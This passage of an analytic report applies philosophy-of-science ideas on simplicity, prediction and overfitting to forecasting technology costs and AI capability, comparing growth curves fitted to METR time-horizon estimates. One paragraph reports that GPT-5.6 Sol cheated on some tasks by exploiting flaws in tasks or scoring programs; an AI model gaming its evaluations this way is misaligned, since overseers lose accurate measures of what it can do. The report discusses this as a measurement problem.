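The argument is a serious problem for Kuipers, who lets simplicity count only between equally successful theories. A theory that corrects Mercury's orbit and makes gold spheres repel each other is more successful than Newton's, so its complexity never counts against it in that comparison. Kuipers has a partial defence, which is to remove the claim about gold spheres and keep the correction for Mercury. The shortened theory is simpler and equally successful so far, so Kuipers can prefer it. It is Newton's theory with one false prediction corrected, which is a real but uninteresting improvement. This defence deals with the absurd additions, but it doesn't explain why physicists ignored Levy.

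It also requires some way to tell which theory is simpler. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, points out that anyone can make a theory look like a single hypothesis by writing it as Ξ = 0, where Ξ stands for the theory's whole content. He proposes counting only formulations whose basic quantities people could measure directly, with a central value and an unbroken range of error. He also argues that predictive success cannot replace simplicity, because a threshold of improbability strict enough to exclude every crazy theory that happened to guess right would also exclude much of accepted science.

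### Whether prediction counts for more

A theory accommodates a fact if its author used the fact to build the theory, and predicts the fact otherwise. On this definition, a theory can predict a fact that people already know. Astronomers had measured Mercury's anomalous motion long before 1915, but Zahar counted it as a successful prediction of general relativity because, he claimed, Einstein had not used it to build the theory.

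Predictivists hold that evidence supports a theory more strongly if the theory predicted it. *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (Maher, 1988) lists Leibniz, Huygens and Whewell among those who held a version of this view that depends on whether the evidence was known when the theory was proposed. Whewell argued that a theory could not predict a surprising result correctly by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such predictions impress "the ignorant vulgar" but should not impress scientists.

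Maher argues for predictivism with a coin example. One person watches 99 tosses, recites the results and adds that the 100th toss will be heads. Another person predicts all 100 results before the first toss, also ending with heads, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Both have put forward the same hypothesis, and the same evidence supports it, but most people would trust only the second person about the last toss.

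Suppose the chance that a given person has a reliable way to foresee coin tosses is one in a billion. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly by luck is (1/2)<sup>99</sup>, or about 1.6 × 10<sup>−30</sup>. After 99 correct predictions, a reliable method is about 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> times as probable as luck. Someone who watched the tosses first would recite them correctly with or without a reliable method, so the chance that he has one is still one in a billion.

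The main argument against predictivism is that support should depend on the content of the theory and the evidence, not on the theorist's biography. Syrjänen (2022), in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science*, asks whether we should be less confident in general relativity if somebody had proposed it only after the bending of starlight was common knowledge, even though the theory and the evidence would be exactly the same.

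In some cases, accommodated evidence also clearly gives strong support. Colin Howson imagines someone estimating the proportion of black tickets in an urn by drawing tickets and replacing each one. If 600 of 1,000 draws are black, the hypothesis that about 60% of the tickets are black comes straight from the data, yet the data support it very well. Mayo makes a similar point about a teacher who calculates a class's average test score from the list of scores. The average was bound to fit the list, but a false average would not have fitted.

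These arguments are compatible if prediction is a sign of something else that matters. John Maynard Keynes thought that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason for it, and that this reason is what makes the hypothesis stronger. In Maher's case, the successful predictions are evidence of a reliable method. Marc Lange changes the case so that the 99 tosses alternate between heads and tails. Both people then seem equally credible about the 100th toss, because anyone can see the pattern.

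John Worrall's account is the most useful for judging repairs. He thinks that evidence used to set an adjustable number supports the resulting version of a theory only if the theory's central idea has independent support. The operator can estimate a new home's effect from year 6 alone, by dividing 26 gigawatt-hours by 6,500 homes. The result, 4 megawatt-hours per home, gives the correct 20 gigawatt-hours for year 3 without further adjustment. Year 3 therefore supports the idea that new estates cause the jumps, even though she already knew its figure. The exception repair needs a separate number for each year, so neither year supports it in this way.

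The date of a forecast still matters to someone who cannot see how the forecaster built the model. Peter Lipton argued that scientists are imperfect judges of whether their own adjustments are natural, and a forecast published in advance cannot have been adjusted to fit the outcome. But a successful forecast is weaker evidence if many people tried. If 1,024 people each write down a different sequence of ten coin tosses, one of them is certain to be right. Syrjänen argues similarly that in science many competing theorists look for successful predictions over a long time. He concludes that prediction has at best a modest advantage, and only in limited circumstances.

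### Overfitting and Akaike's criterion

Adjustable parameters also cause trouble when nobody is trying to rescue a model. Data contain accidental variation as well as a pattern, and a model with more parameters can fit more of that variation. This improves its fit to the old data but may worsen its predictions of new data, a problem called overfitting. For example, a polynomial with 20 adjustable coefficients can pass exactly through any 20 points with different x-values, but it usually swings wildly between them.

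Suppose the operator has records of demand and temperature for 20 winter days. She measures how badly a curve fits by its residual sum of squares (RSS), the sum of the squared differences between the curve and the data. A straight line, with two parameters, has an RSS of 4.0, while a parabola, with three, has an RSS of 3.8. The parabola had to fit at least as well, because a straight line is a parabola with no curvature.

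The statistician Hirotugu Akaike found a way to correct for this advantage. Under certain assumptions, the total log score of a fitted model on the data used to fit it is too high by about k, the number of parameters, as an estimate of its score on a fresh data set of the same size. Akaike's criterion (AIC) subtracts k and multiplies the result by −2, so lower values are better. If the errors are normally distributed with the same variance throughout, then apart from a constant that is the same for every model,

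AIC = n ln(RSS/n) + 2k,

where n is the number of data points. For the operator's curves:

- The line has an AIC of 20 ln(4.0/20) + 2 × 2 = −28.2.
- The parabola has an AIC of 20 ln(3.8/20) + 2 × 3 = −27.2.

The line is preferable, although it fits worse. The parabola would have needed an RSS below about 3.62 to be preferable. The margin is small, since a difference of 1 in AIC corresponds to an estimated difference of only half a unit in the total log score for 20 new points.

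Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober brought this result to philosophers' attention in 1994. They argued that it helps explain why simpler and less ad hoc theories predict better. On their account, simplicity is part of the estimate of how well a model will predict, whereas Kuipers uses it only to break ties. AIC also gives a reason to add a parameter if it improves the fit enough.

The aim here is accurate prediction, which can conflict with the search for truth. The parabola cannot be less probable than the line, because every straight line is a parabola with zero curvature. Someone who wanted only the model most likely to be true would therefore never choose the line. Sober (2002) observes in *Instrumentalism, Parsimony, and the Akaike Framework* that scientists often decline to reject models they know are false. This is reasonable if a false model with few parameters predicts better than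 a more realistic one whose parameters they cannot estimate accurately.

AIC, in the form above, assumes that:

- The new data come from the same process as the old, under the same range of conditions.
- The errors are independent and normally distributed, with the same variance throughout.
- The sample is large compared with the number of parameters.
- The model is close enough to the truth for k to be roughly the right correction.

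The last assumption may fail for a badly refuted model, which can need a larger or smaller correction. The assumption about conditions matters even more to forecasters. If the operator's 20 days had temperatures between −5 and 10 °C, AIC estimates how accurately each curve would predict demand on other days in that range. It gives no estimate for a day at −20 °C, when every heater may already be running and demand may stop rising. Forecasts of later years nearly always have this problem to some extent, because those years fall outside the dates in the data.

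AIC also fails to prevent a determined person from hiding a repair. Suppose the operator fits the parabola and then declares the best-fitting curvature to be a constant of her model. The RSS is still 3.8, but she now counts only two parameters, so the AIC becomes −29.2, which is better than the line's. Forster and Sober raised this kind of problem themselves. *Simplicity and the Sub Family Problem for Model Selection* traces it to the choice of models, and argues that balancing fit against simplicity works only if one has a reason, independent of the current data, to consider each model. The operator would have such a reason if engineers had measured the curvature in another town.

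### Moore's law against Wright's law

Researchers who forecast technology costs have compared several simple laws, none of which is exactly true. The best known are Moore's law, under which cost falls by a constant percentage each year, and Wright's law, under which it falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Theodore Wright proposed his law for aircraft in 1936. Moore's law was originally about the number of components on a computer chip, but forecasters now apply a general version to other technologies.

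*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six laws on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy technologies and beer, using 10 to 39 years of cost and production data for each. In the table, t is time, q is annual production, x is cumulative production, and the other letters are constants fitted to each technology.

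| Law | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Bx<sup>−w</sup> | Best forecasts |
| Wright with a one-year lag | As above, with the previous year's x | Similar to Wright |
| Moore | Be<sup>−mt</sup> | Close to Wright, slightly worse at long range |
| Goddard | Bq<sup>−s</sup> | Worse at short range |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Bq<sup>−s</sup>x<sup>−w</sup> | Worse at long range |
| Nordhaus | Be<sup>−mt</sup>x<sup>−w</sup> | Large, inconsistent errors |

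They used hindcasting, which means choosing a past date, fitting each law only to data from before it, and forecasting the later years. They repeated this for different starting dates and measured each error as the absolute difference between the logarithms of the forecast and actual costs. A forecast of twice the actual cost therefore counts as the same size of error as a forecast of half, and errors can be compared between cheap and expensive technologies.

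Errors at different dates were correlated and grew with the length of the forecast, so Nagy and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the square root of the error. For all the laws in the final comparison, this root error started fairly high and rose by roughly 0.025 with each additional year of the forecast. They had already dropped Nordhaus's law from that comparison because it fitted past data well but forecast badly, which is a sign of overfitting. They suspected that the extra parameter in the law of Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen also caused its poor long-range forecasts.

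The differences between the laws were small. At the 5% level, Goddard's law had a significantly higher initial error than any of the others, but Moore's law was only borderline rejected in favour of Wright's. The choice of technology mattered about ten times as much as the choice of law. Kuipers's definition would probably not have ranked the laws, because with so many noisy series, each law is likely to do better than the others on at least one.

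Moore's and Wright's laws performed almost equally well because production usually grows exponentially. If cumulative production x grows as e<sup>gt</sup> and cost falls as e<sup>−mt</sup>, then cost is proportional to x<sup>−m/g</sup>, which is Wright's law with w = m/g. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) includes data on solar panels. The logarithm of their price fell by 0.121 a year, while that of their cumulative production rose by 0.318. The ratio is 0.38, the same as the value of w that Lafond and colleagues estimated directly.

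The test also helped Wright's law by taking cumulative production as given, when a real forecaster would first have to predict it. Lafond and colleagues likewise assumed that future production was known when they compared the two laws on 51 technologies, using six years of data for each forecast. Wright's law still did only slightly better, and the two laws usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. Lafond and colleagues took their data mostly from published studies of experience curves (another name for Wright's law), so the technologies were not a representative sample.

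Other researchers have reached different conclusions. Lafond and colleagues report that Alberth found Wright's law far better in 2008, while Magee and others found in 2016 that costs fell exponentially even where experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially. *Technological knowledge progress* applied the same family of laws to technological knowledge in 66 developing and emerging economies, with mixed results. Under Goddard's law, these countries would double their rate of progress in a little over five years, whereas under Wright's law slow learning delays the doubling by 18 years. A law that has predicted product costs well therefore may not work for a different quantity. For costs, *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) still calls Moore's and Wright's laws the two best statistical methods so far.

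Researchers have also estimated how far such forecasts are likely to miss. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated Moore's law as a random walk with drift, in which the logarithm of cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock. They tested this on 53 technologies. In the simplest version, the variance of the forecast error is

K²(τ + τ²/m),

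where K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. For solar panels K is about 0.15. With m = 5 and τ = 10, the standard deviation of the error is 0.15 × √30 ≈ 0.82, so a typical miss is by a factor of about 2.3 in either direction. Two thirds of the variance comes from not knowing the trend accurately, and only one third from future shocks. Farmer and Lafond found that a version allowing for correlated shocks described the actual errors well.

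Moore's and Wright's laws make different predictions if the growth rate of production changes. Suppose cumulative production of solar panels began to grow at twice its usual rate. With the figures above, Wright's law implies that prices would fall by about 21% a year, while Moore's law implies that they would continue to fall by about 11%. A government that subsidises solar panels to make them cheaper is relying on Wright's law, since under Moore's law the subsidy would not affect the price. Nagy and colleagues could not settle this because their data included too few cases in which production had departed from exponential growth.

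## Which growth curve has best predicted AI capability

Much like the researchers who compared Moore's law with Wright's, forecasters of AI capability have a few simple growth curves and a short, noisy record, and nobody expects any of the curves to be exactly true. Much of the record comes from METR, a research non-profit that estimates the time horizons of AI models such as GPT-5. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The predictive models to compare are the curves that describe how this horizon grows.

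### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method, which has four steps:

- Collect tasks. METR used 170, mostly from software engineering and machine learning. Picking out the shell script from a list of four files takes a person 3 seconds, while making a trading program run 30 times faster takes 8 hours.
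- Time people on them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, so a task that took two people 40 and 90 minutes has a length of 60 minutes. Researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks without such times.
- Run each AI model about eight times on each task, and mark every attempt as a success or a failure.
- Fit a curve to each AI model's results:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>)

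Here p is the chance of completing a task of length t, and β determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which p is one half. With a horizon of 60 minutes and β = 0.86, an AI model would complete about 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of 4-hour tasks. It would complete 80% of 12-minute tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were typically four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

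The hour in a one-hour horizon measures human labour, not how long an AI model can work alone. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) warns against confusing the two. One of the method's main developers adds there that many people overstate how precise the estimates are.

### Several doubling times from one record

METR then compares horizons with release dates. If the horizon doubles every D days, an AI model released d days after one with a horizon of h<sub>0</sub> should have a horizon of

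h<sub>0</sub> × 2<sup>d/D</sup>.

Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon of AI models doubled every 207 days, or about seven months (95% interval: 166 to 240 days), from GPT-2 in 2019, which had a horizon of 2 seconds, to OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. A straight line and a hyperbola both fitted poorly.

The researchers also tested the exponential curve against older AI models. They started with models from 2023 and 2024, then wrote tasks lasting a few seconds to measure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The older models roughly followed the trend suggested by the newer ones.

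METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks and re-estimated the doubling time. The result depends heavily on the starting year, as the table shows. Brackets give 95% intervals where METR published them.

| Start of fit | Original tasks | Expanded tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

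The 197-day figure combines new estimates with old ones for pre-2023 AI models, which METR did not retest. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) used data up to April 2026 and found a doubling time of 129 days since 2023, with an interval of 102 to 154 days.

The choice of tasks also affects the measured growth rate. When METR switched to a new set of tasks, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. This made growth since 2023 look considerably faster, although the models themselves had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

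### A contest between two curves

One way to compare the rates is to start two curves from the same AI model and see which gives better values for the others. METR has not published this comparison, so the curve values below were calculated for this report from METR's January 2026 estimates and the models' release dates. Both curves start at 60 minutes, METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released on 24 February 2025. One curve doubles every 207 days. The other doubles every 120 days, which is close to the estimated doubling times for the period since 2023. All values are in minutes, and an asterisk marks a value outside METR's 95% interval.

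| AI model | Release | METR's estimate | 207-day curve | 120-day curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | March 2023 | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | 5.5 | 1.0* |
| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | 12.2* | 3.8 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 (74–201) | 71* | 81 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 (117–480) | 104* | 155 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 (170–729) | 150* | 290 |

The faster curve passes through all three 95% intervals for the later AI models, and the slower curve misses all three. Only the slower curve passes through the interval for the first version of GPT-4. If missing a 95% interval counts as refutation, both curves are refuted. Kuipers's Rule of Success favours neither, because each curve succeeds where the other fails.

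This is a harsh way to refute a growth curve, because nobody expects every new AI model to fall exactly on it. The slower curve's three misses are also not independent. Kwa and colleagues found that errors are highly correlated between AI models, since an unusually easy set of tasks raises all their horizons.

When the Rule of Success doesn't decide between the two curves, an error score can. On the logarithmic measure that Nagy and colleagues used for technology costs, the slower curve's average absolute error over the five AI models is 0.74, which means it typically misses by a factor of about 2.1. The faster curve's average error is 0.43, or a factor of about 1.5.

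The faster curve also has the lower squared error, but only because of the later version of GPT-4. Without that version, the faster curve still has the lower absolute error (0.53 against 0.62), but its squared error is higher (0.48 against 0.40) because its value for the first GPT-4 is too low by a factor of 3.6. A forecaster who cares about the next few years has good reason to give more weight to the recent AI models, and the faster curve is closer for all of them.

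The starting point is also uncertain, since METR's interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet runs from 32 to 106 minutes. If its true horizon were between 99 and 106 minutes, the faster curve would pass through all five intervals. No starting value would take the slower curve through all five, because it would have to start at 68 minutes or more to reach Claude Opus 4.5 and at 37 or less to fit the later GPT-4. Without the later GPT-4, a start between 69 and 75 minutes would take it through the remaining intervals. These adjustments assume that the other estimates would not change, which is doubtful because the errors are correlated.

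One can also look for what Kuipers calls a success-preserving synthesis. A curve that starts at 60 minutes and doubles every 150 days gives 2.2, 6.7, 76, 128 and 212 minutes, all inside METR's intervals, so on this record it is more successful than either of the other two. But any doubling time between 137 and 158 days would have worked, and it is easy to pick one after seeing the intervals. Whether 150 days is a discovery or only a compromise depends on how well the curve predicts results for AI models that weren't used to choose it.

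### What each curve had already seen

The 207-day curve faced a harder test than the 120-day curve. The 207-day rate comes from a fit that ended with o3, so the results for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were new data. The curve misses o3 even though o3 was in the fit. Kwa and colleagues had noticed that o3 was above the long-run trend by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). The 120-day rate reflects estimates from 2026, after METR had measured every AI model in the table, so its good record is mostly accommodation of known results.

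Still, METR raised the possibility of faster growth before most of these results were in. According to *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, METR's original report noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months, although this rested on only six data points. Starting from 60 minutes, growth at any rate in that range gives predictions within the intervals for o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. This is a predictive success, but the test was not severe, since the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 alone runs from under 3 hours to over 12.

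*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months later, overlap substantially, although users could easily tell that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more capable. Such data can show a trend over several years but are much less useful for choosing between curves over a few months.

### Results from 2026

AI models from 2026 provide a better test because the curves' predictions differ more by then. The next table extends all the curves from a starting point of 60 minutes in February 2025, including the 150-day compromise and METR's 89-day rate since 2024. Values are in hours and assume mid-month releases.

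| | Claude Opus 4.6, February | Claude Mythos Preview, April | GPT-5.6 Sol, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207-day curve | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 150-day curve | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 120-day curve | 8 | 11 | 16 |
| 89-day curve | 16 | 26 | 41 |
| METR's estimate | 12 | 17.4 | 11, 71 or over 270 |

The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). METR says its intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction, which would be 6 to 24 hours here. The 120-day and 89-day curves fall inside that range and the other two fall below it. The compromise curve is one of those two, so it fails its first new test despite its perfect record on the earlier data.

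That failure depends on a few tasks. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and without them the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. A factor of two either way then gives a range of about 3.6 to 14.4 hours. The 150-day curve's prediction now falls inside the range and the 89-day curve's falls outside it, while the 207-day curve's is still too low.

METR traced nearly all of the difference to a handful of long machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that Claude Opus 4.6 had memorised these problems. METR suspects the model is simply good at problems of this kind. Either set of tasks is a reasonable choice, but the choice changes the verdict on two of the four curves.

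The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, 17.4 hours, is above every curve except the 89-day one. Malo and colleagues point out that METR considers its measurements reliable only up to 16 hours, but the estimate is still evidence that the other curves were too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR staff member, notes that extending the 2019 to 2025 trend from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. METR's estimate was already close to that by the spring.

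METR's June 2026 post gave GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours. The figure depends on how METR scored attempts in which the AI model cheated by exploiting a flaw in a task or its scoring program instead of doing the work. The compromise curve is closest if the figure is 11 hours and the 89-day curve if it is 71, but every curve is too low by a factor of more than six if it is 270. More data of the same kind will not settle what counts as completing a task, so a forecaster must decide that before judging which curve predicted best.

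*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR's chart ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026. Malo and colleagues confirm that METR no longer actively updates the series, so it has no horizons for newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, and the comparison stops at Mythos for now. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that METR may skip some releases altogether, so the record is also selective.

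### Curves that level off or speed up

All the curves so far are exponential and differ only in their rate. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, propose an S-shaped curve instead, which grows quickly at first and then levels off. They fitted one to METR's original estimates for 15 leading AI models up to November 2025. Its inflection point, after which growth slows, was 6 June 2025, so on this curve the slowdown had already begun. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

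That comparison favours the S-curve for reasons unrelated to how well it predicts future horizons. Ge and colleagues chose its parameters to minimise squared error in the horizons themselves, whereas METR had minimised squared error in their logarithms. The comparison then scores both curves by squared error in the horizons, which only the S-curve was fitted to minimise. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the results are not directly comparable. The S-curve also has three adjustable parameters while the exponential has two, and the comparison measures both curves' errors on data used for fitting.

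Akaike's criterion would not have helped much. With 15 AI models, the S-curve's third parameter worsens its score by 2 points, but its better fit improves the score by about 38. The criterion also does not apply to predictions for later dates.

The S-curve that fitted the old data best was far too low for the next year's results. An S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. METR's original estimates were 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 138 minutes for GPT-5 in August. If the fitted curve was between these values at its inflection point in June, its ceiling is between about 3.1 and 4.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours eight months later. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, but raising the ceiling by 55%, as METR did with its estimate for GPT-5, brings it to at most about 7 hours.

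Ge and colleagues offered it to show how fragile the case for exponential growth is, not as a forecast, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible. They also propose a more complex curve, in which overall capability depends on the product of two S-curves, one for an AI model's basic ability and one for the gains from training it to reason step by step. The inflection points are in November 2024 for basic ability and June 2026 for reasoning, so rapid growth early in 2026 counts less clearly against this version.

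The product of several S-curves can look exponential for a long time, because as one technique levels off, another begins to improve. On this account, an exponential that has predicted well so far did so because new techniques kept arriving, and it will fail when they stop. The account is hard to test on METR's record, because it makes the same predictions as the exponential until the last technique levels off.

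Growth could also be faster than exponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. METR's estimated doubling time falls from 197 to 131 to 89 days as the starting year of the fit gets later. Faster-than-exponential growth would produce this pattern, but so would a single increase in the growth rate around 2024. The three fits use overlapping data, so they are not three separate signs of acceleration.

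Kwa and colleagues considered a double exponential, which allows doubling times to shrink, but rejected it because it includes the ordinary exponential as a special case and they expected it to overfit with only 12 leading AI models. They rejected S-curves for a similar reason, since the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential. Moss (2026) states the general problem in his title, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. Results from 2026 are evidence against an early plateau, but they do not show whether doubling times are still shrinking.

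### How far to trust the horizons

Kuipers's link between success and truth assumes that the data are correct, and METR has already had to correct its data. On 3 March 2026 it removed a feature of its fitting procedure that had made every AI model's success curve slightly too shallow. METR reports that this lowered the estimated horizons of recent AI models by up to 20% and had less effect on those of earlier models.

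The estimates in the first contest date from January, before the correction. If the correction lowered both ends of the intervals for o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 13% and left Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 60 minutes, the 207-day curve would pass through all three intervals. Its misses there were small enough that one change in the analysis could remove them. The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 already includes the correction, so the 207-day curve's much larger miss on that model is better evidence against it.

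The formula for the success curve can also lower an AI model's horizon when its results improve. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into successes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The formula treats failures on very easy tasks as almost impossible for a capable model, so a few of them make the whole curve shallower. A shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, and there are no tasks over 30 hours to constrain it at that end.

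The data is weakest for long tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people 8 hours or less. The expanded set has 31 tasks of at least 8 hours, but METR timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the rest. Medium-length tasks were scarce too. *How to game the METR plot* (2025) counts only 14 between one and four hours, the range where most of 2025's progress took place. It warns that an AI company could improve its score by training on the topics of these tasks, which are public.

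The task lengths are rough estimates. METR calculates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. METR's overestimates are probably largest for the tasks that appear longest, which would inflate the highest horizons. METR estimates that correcting for this might lower Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, but it is very unsure of the size of the effect.

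The lowest of METR's adjusted figures, which also leaves out public tasks, is 5 hours 9 minutes. The 207-day curve predicts 3.3 hours for that month, which is still too low by a factor of about 1.5, and the 120-day curve predicts 7.8 hours, which is too high by about the same factor. So under the choices least favourable to recent AI models, the faster curve loses its advantage on Claude Opus 4.6.

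The older part of the record has a different fault. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI models by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated from the data how difficulty rises with length. They found that 30-minute tasks were barely more difficult for AI models than 2-minute tasks, while outside that range difficulty rose about as METR assumes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

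They tested their two new statistical models with proper scoring rules. They divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and scored each model's predictions for each group after fitting it to the other four. Both new models scored better than a version of METR's method on all 12 measures. The gains were largest for AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these AI models fell outside METR's original 95% intervals.

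Both versions of GPT-4 are in that range, and they are the only point where the slower curve beat the faster one. The versions were released eight months apart, and METR's estimates for them are 3.5 and 3.6 minutes, so the faster curve predicted more than one doubling that the estimates don't show. But human time is such a poor guide to difficulty in that range that nobody can place either version precisely, so the slower curve's one success is only weak evidence in its favour.

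Nguyen and Fithian also calculated a general ability score for each AI model, based on which tasks it completed and how difficult those tasks were for AI models. After rescaling, these scores almost exactly matched the logarithms of METR's published horizons. METR's figures may therefore be a better record of ability than of task length. Forecasters can use them largely as they stand to predict ability, but should be more careful when using them to judge whether an AI model could do 10 minutes of human work.

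None of this undermines the finding that horizons have grown roughly exponentially, which Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute. They point out that release dates are not used to estimate the horizons. The nearly flat range also cannot explain the speed of recent growth, because the rise from 60 minutes to 12 hours happened entirely above that range.

### Cyber tasks and a broader index

Growth also appears faster on another measure, which suggests that METR's tasks are not the only reason for the change. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, tracks the length of the cyber-security tasks they can complete. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that the institute first estimated a doubling time of eight months and later revised it to 4.7 months. New AI models then exceeded even the faster trend.

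An eight-month doubling time means growth by a factor of about 2.8 a year, and a 4.7-month doubling time means a factor of about 5.9. The revised trend took account of the earlier surprise and still predicted too little. That is no reason to return to the original estimate, which was even further below the new results. Both trends are refuted, but the faster one was the better forecast for the new AI models. This agrees with METR's record, though the two sets of results are not fully independent, because both organisations test AI models from the same few companies and measure difficulty by how long tasks take people.

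Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks into one score, its Capabilities Index. It uses statistical methods related to those of Nguyen and Fithian and does not convert the score into human time. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch found that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Using data up to September 2026, it estimated that the best score had risen 14 points a year since September 2024. Unlike METR's chart, the index covers the newest AI models. The best score rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year.

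In METR's data, equal steps in ability correspond roughly to equal multiples of the time horizon. If the same holds for Epoch's index, a constant number of points a year implies a constant doubling time. The index then suggests that growth in time horizons sped up once, in 2024, and has since continued at about that faster rate. This counts against a single seven-month doubling time for the whole period and against an S-curve that levelled off in 2025. The index also shows no sign that doubling times have kept shrinking.

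The inference depends on the choice of scale. The statistical method alone determines the size of a point on Epoch's index, and a different scale could rank every AI model in the same order but show an accelerating rise instead of a steady one. METR's scale has a more natural unit, but the flat range between 2 and 30 minutes shows that equal steps in human time need not be equal increases in difficulty for an AI model. Forecasters who disagree about whether progress is speeding up should therefore first agree on what quantity they are forecasting.

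## From a past record to a long-range capability forecast

A forecaster who has found the growth curve with the best recent record still has to decide how far ahead to extrapolate it. Suppose AI models had a time horizon of 16 hours in mid-March 2026, close to METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview that spring. Reaching 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, requires log<sub>2</sub>(167/16) ≈ 3.4 doublings. That would take 301 days at METR's rate since 2024 (89 days per doubling), 406 days at 120 days per doubling, and 700 days at the long-run rate of 207 days per doubling.

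### How similar curves part company

Growth may also speed up along the way. Suppose the first doubling takes 120 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The first n doublings then take

120 × (1 − 0.9<sup>n</sup>)/0.1 days

in total, so the horizon reaches 167 hours after about 360 days. However many doublings there are, the total never exceeds 120/0.1 = 1,200 days, so this curve becomes infinite in June 2029. The table shows when each curve reaches three horizons.

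| Curve | Working month (167 hours) | Working year (2,000 hours) | Ten working years (20,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89-day | January 2027 | November 2027 | September 2028 |
| 120-day | April 2027 | June 2028 | July 2029 |
| 207-day | February 2028 | February 2030 | January 2032 |
| Shrinking, from 120 days | March 2027 | November 2027 | May 2028 |

The shrinking curve reaches a working month only 46 days before the 120-day curve, but reaches ten working years more than 14 months before. Results from the first year would barely help a forecaster choose between them, because METR's intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction. The curves don't differ by that much until August 2027, when the 120-day curve is at about 300 hours and the shrinking curve is at about 600.

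The log score can quantify this. If METR's intervals reflect normally distributed errors in the logarithm of the horizon, the result from an AI model released 360 days after the starting point would favour the true curve over the other by odds of only about 1.3 to 1, on average. If the choice were between the 120-day and 207-day curves, the odds would be about 21 to 1. A year of results can therefore expose a wrong doubling time, but it can't show whether the doubling time is slowly shrinking. Correlated errors between AI models limit how much testing more of them would help.

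The same thing happens with real data. *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025), by a physicist who writes under the name titotal, fits two three-parameter curves to METR's early estimates. Both curves grow faster than exponentially, and they fit almost equally well. By 2030, one gives an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

The measuring scale adds another uncertainty, because nobody knows whether tasks that take people weeks include another nearly flat stretch like the one Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. If they do, horizons could increase suddenly there even if ability keeps improving at its usual rate.

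### Changes of regime

Every extrapolation relies on an auxiliary assumption, that whatever drove past growth will keep driving it in the same way. Suppose horizons double every 120 days for the first 180 days, until mid-September 2026. At least four futures share that record:

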